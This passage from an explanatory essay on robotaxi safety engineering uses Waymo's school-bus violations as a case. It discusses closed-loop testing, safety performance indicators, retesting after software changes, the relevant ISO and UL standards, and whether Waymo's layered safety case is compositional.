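The fourth step is to test the interactions in closed loop. Engineers can make each component's assumption false one at a time, for example by hiding the stop arms behind a passing van or having the agent give the car a wrong answer. They should also combine these failures, because some hazards appear only when three or more parts interact. Six assumptions that can each be true or false have only 64 combinations, so engineers can simulate all of them on many streets.

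If the car drives on after one wrong answer in a test, the allocation is too weak, even if the agent almost always answers correctly. The engineers could then require the car to detect the folded arms itself. Whole-system test results should be used in this way to revise the component requirements.

The last step is to monitor the assumptions once the cars are in service, since some will turn out to be false and others will stop being true.

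### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement attached to a claim in the safety case, with a limit beyond which the claim is in doubt. An ordinary performance figure, such as the average wait for a ride, may be unrelated to any safety claim. Schubert and colleagues trace the term to work on checking a safety case's assumptions during operation, and cite a method that uses STPA's loss scenarios to decide what to monitor.

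For the school bus constraint, the top-level indicator is the number of violations per thousand encounters with a loading bus. Component indicators could include how often an agent wrongly reports a bus as clear, and how often the tracker drops its "loading" mark while the stop arms are still out. These can reveal mistakes before any car passes a bus, because another component may correct them. Monitoring both levels, as Black and Koopman did, also helps find gaps in the table of assumptions. The table is incomplete if a car passes a bus while every component indicator is within its limit.

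The company has to set the limits before it sees the results. Suppose the safety case allows one violation in 10,000 encounters and the fleet meets 5,000 loading buses a week. At that rate, the company should expect one violation every two weeks on average. If the claim is true, four or more in two weeks would happen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, so four would be a sensible point at which to restrict driving and investigate, without waiting for an injury.

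The company needs a source independent of the cars' own logs, such as the cameras on Austin's buses, because a car that never detects a bus will not record an encounter. It also has to divide the results by software version, or thousands of good encounters with an old release could hide a fault in a new one.

### What a software change reopens

The same table can show what to redo after a software change. A change to one component means repeating its own tests and the closed-loop tests of the related constraint, reviewing every claim that relies on its output, and restarting the count for the field indicators. If the detector changes, the brake results remain valid. The agents need to repeat their test only if the new detector sends them different kinds of questions.

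Waymo's August 2025 release changed the predictions used by the function that moves a car out of a bus's way. With this table, the change should have led engineers to recheck the guarantee that the planner waits even if another function requests movement, but only if someone had recorded the link between the predictions, the function and the guarantee. Engineers therefore also need to run a broad set of closed-loop tests after every change, however harmless it looks, with the broadest retesting for jointly trained networks.

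A gradual release provides a further check. If new software illegally drives past one loading bus in 100, then 300 encounters have a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one violation. If the whole fleet meets 5,000 loading buses a week, a tenth of it would reach 300 encounters in a little over four days. A gradual release can therefore catch a serious fault quickly, but it exposes children to that fault, so it cannot replace the earlier tests. It would also probably miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 encounters.

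### Four standards

Four documents cover most of this work. ISO 26262 addresses hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 21448 addresses hazards that arise without a malfunction. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for a driverless product should include. ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on designing and validating Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. It was still a draft when Waymo described its safety case in 2023, and ISO published it in 2025.

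| Standard and edition | Interactions | Human roles | Field monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Integration tests; analysis of failures that spread or share a cause | Rates each hazard partly by whether people could control it | A process for collecting and assessing safety incidents |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Conditions on the road that expose a weakness in sensors, software or specifications | Reasonably foreseeable misuse | A search for hazards that nobody knew about at release |
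| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Arguments about the complete product and the systems that support it | Riders, other road users and the staff who operate and maintain the vehicles | SPIs linked to claims in the safety case |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Verification and validation of the ADS within the vehicle | The users of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles | Guidance for the period after deployment |

ISO 26262 covers a camera cable that works loose near a school bus, and ISO 21448 covers low sun that hides the bus's lamps. A support agent's wrong answer fits most naturally under UL 4600, because that standard's safety case extends to the people who support the car. If a company followed only ISO 26262, its cars could be free of faults and still pass school buses that are loading.

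ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers try to make known hazardous scenarios rarer and to discover the unknown ones. If nobody at Waymo had considered that a car might stop correctly for a bus and then drive on after a wrong answer, that scenario was unknown and hazardous until January 2026. It then became known, and engineers could test it. Yang and colleagues argue that analysts can make this search complete by using a control structure, because the scenarios result from interactions within that structure. That seems too optimistic, since analysts can leave a controller or a road user out of it.

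As *Risk Management Core* (2023) explains, a car carries some residual risk even when it behaves as specified, and ISO 21448 requires developers to state how much they will accept. Deciding on that amount is harder. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticizes an industry white paper for definitions that give developers "an outsized vote" on what risk is acceptable. The white paper also sets a goal of fewer crashes on average than human drivers have. A fleet could meet that goal and still pass buses that are loading passengers, so the goal cannot replace the constraint against passing them.

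None of the four standards sets a permissible rate for passing school buses. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on how companies should show they are ready to deploy.

### Is Waymo's framework compositional?

Waymo's 2020 framework divided safety into hardware, behavioural and operational layers. The hardware layer covers the base vehicle, sensors, computers and their interfaces. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) notes that the company now calls this layer "architectural". The behavioural layer covers how the car drives. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes how Waymo evaluates this by whether the car avoids crashes, completes trips and follows the rules of the road. The operational layer includes remote assistance, roadside help, riders and maintenance.

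The safety case that Trent Victor, a Waymo researcher, presents in a set of slides is compositional. Its top-level claim is that the service has no unreasonable risk, and a separate risk assessment for each layer supports that claim. If the argument stopped there, it would also have to assume that no hazards arise between the layers.

Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes safety as "an emergent development property" and states that a thorough assessment is possible only for the whole service, including its support staff. Waymo's layers classify hazards more than they divide the car into parts. For example, a simulated drive in the behavioural layer already combines perception, prediction and planning.

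Waymo's 2025 paper lists twelve criteria for approving a release, some of which cover all three layers. One requires a safety analysis of architectural, behavioural and operational hazards. Another compares predicted crash rates with human ones. According to the paper, no single method is sufficient, and adding up all the risks into one number is not currently achievable. Waymo therefore considers the results together to decide before release whether the car is safe enough, then checks that decision against later crash data. This is close to the combination described above, and better than either extreme.

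Hazards that cross the boundaries between layers could still cause problems. The paper assigns compliance with road rules only to the behavioural layer, although remote agents, who belong to the operational layer, can contribute to a violation. It also assigns improper stops only to the behavioural layer, yet many cars were waiting for remote agents during the San Francisco blackout. The criteria could still cover such cases, because the road-rules criterion includes monitoring of actual driving and the criterion for stops accounts for the scale of deployment. But somebody has to be responsible for a hazard that crosses two layers.

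Outsiders cannot tell how well this works in practice. Waymo describes its 2023 publication as presenting methods rather than results, and acknowledges Leveson's concern that safety cases tend to favour evidence that confirms them. In 2025, Favarò and colleagues left out the numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. The road-rules criterion compares the car's per-encounter success rate against a target, but Waymo has not published the target for school buses or the rate that its August 2025 release achieved before it went out to the fleet.
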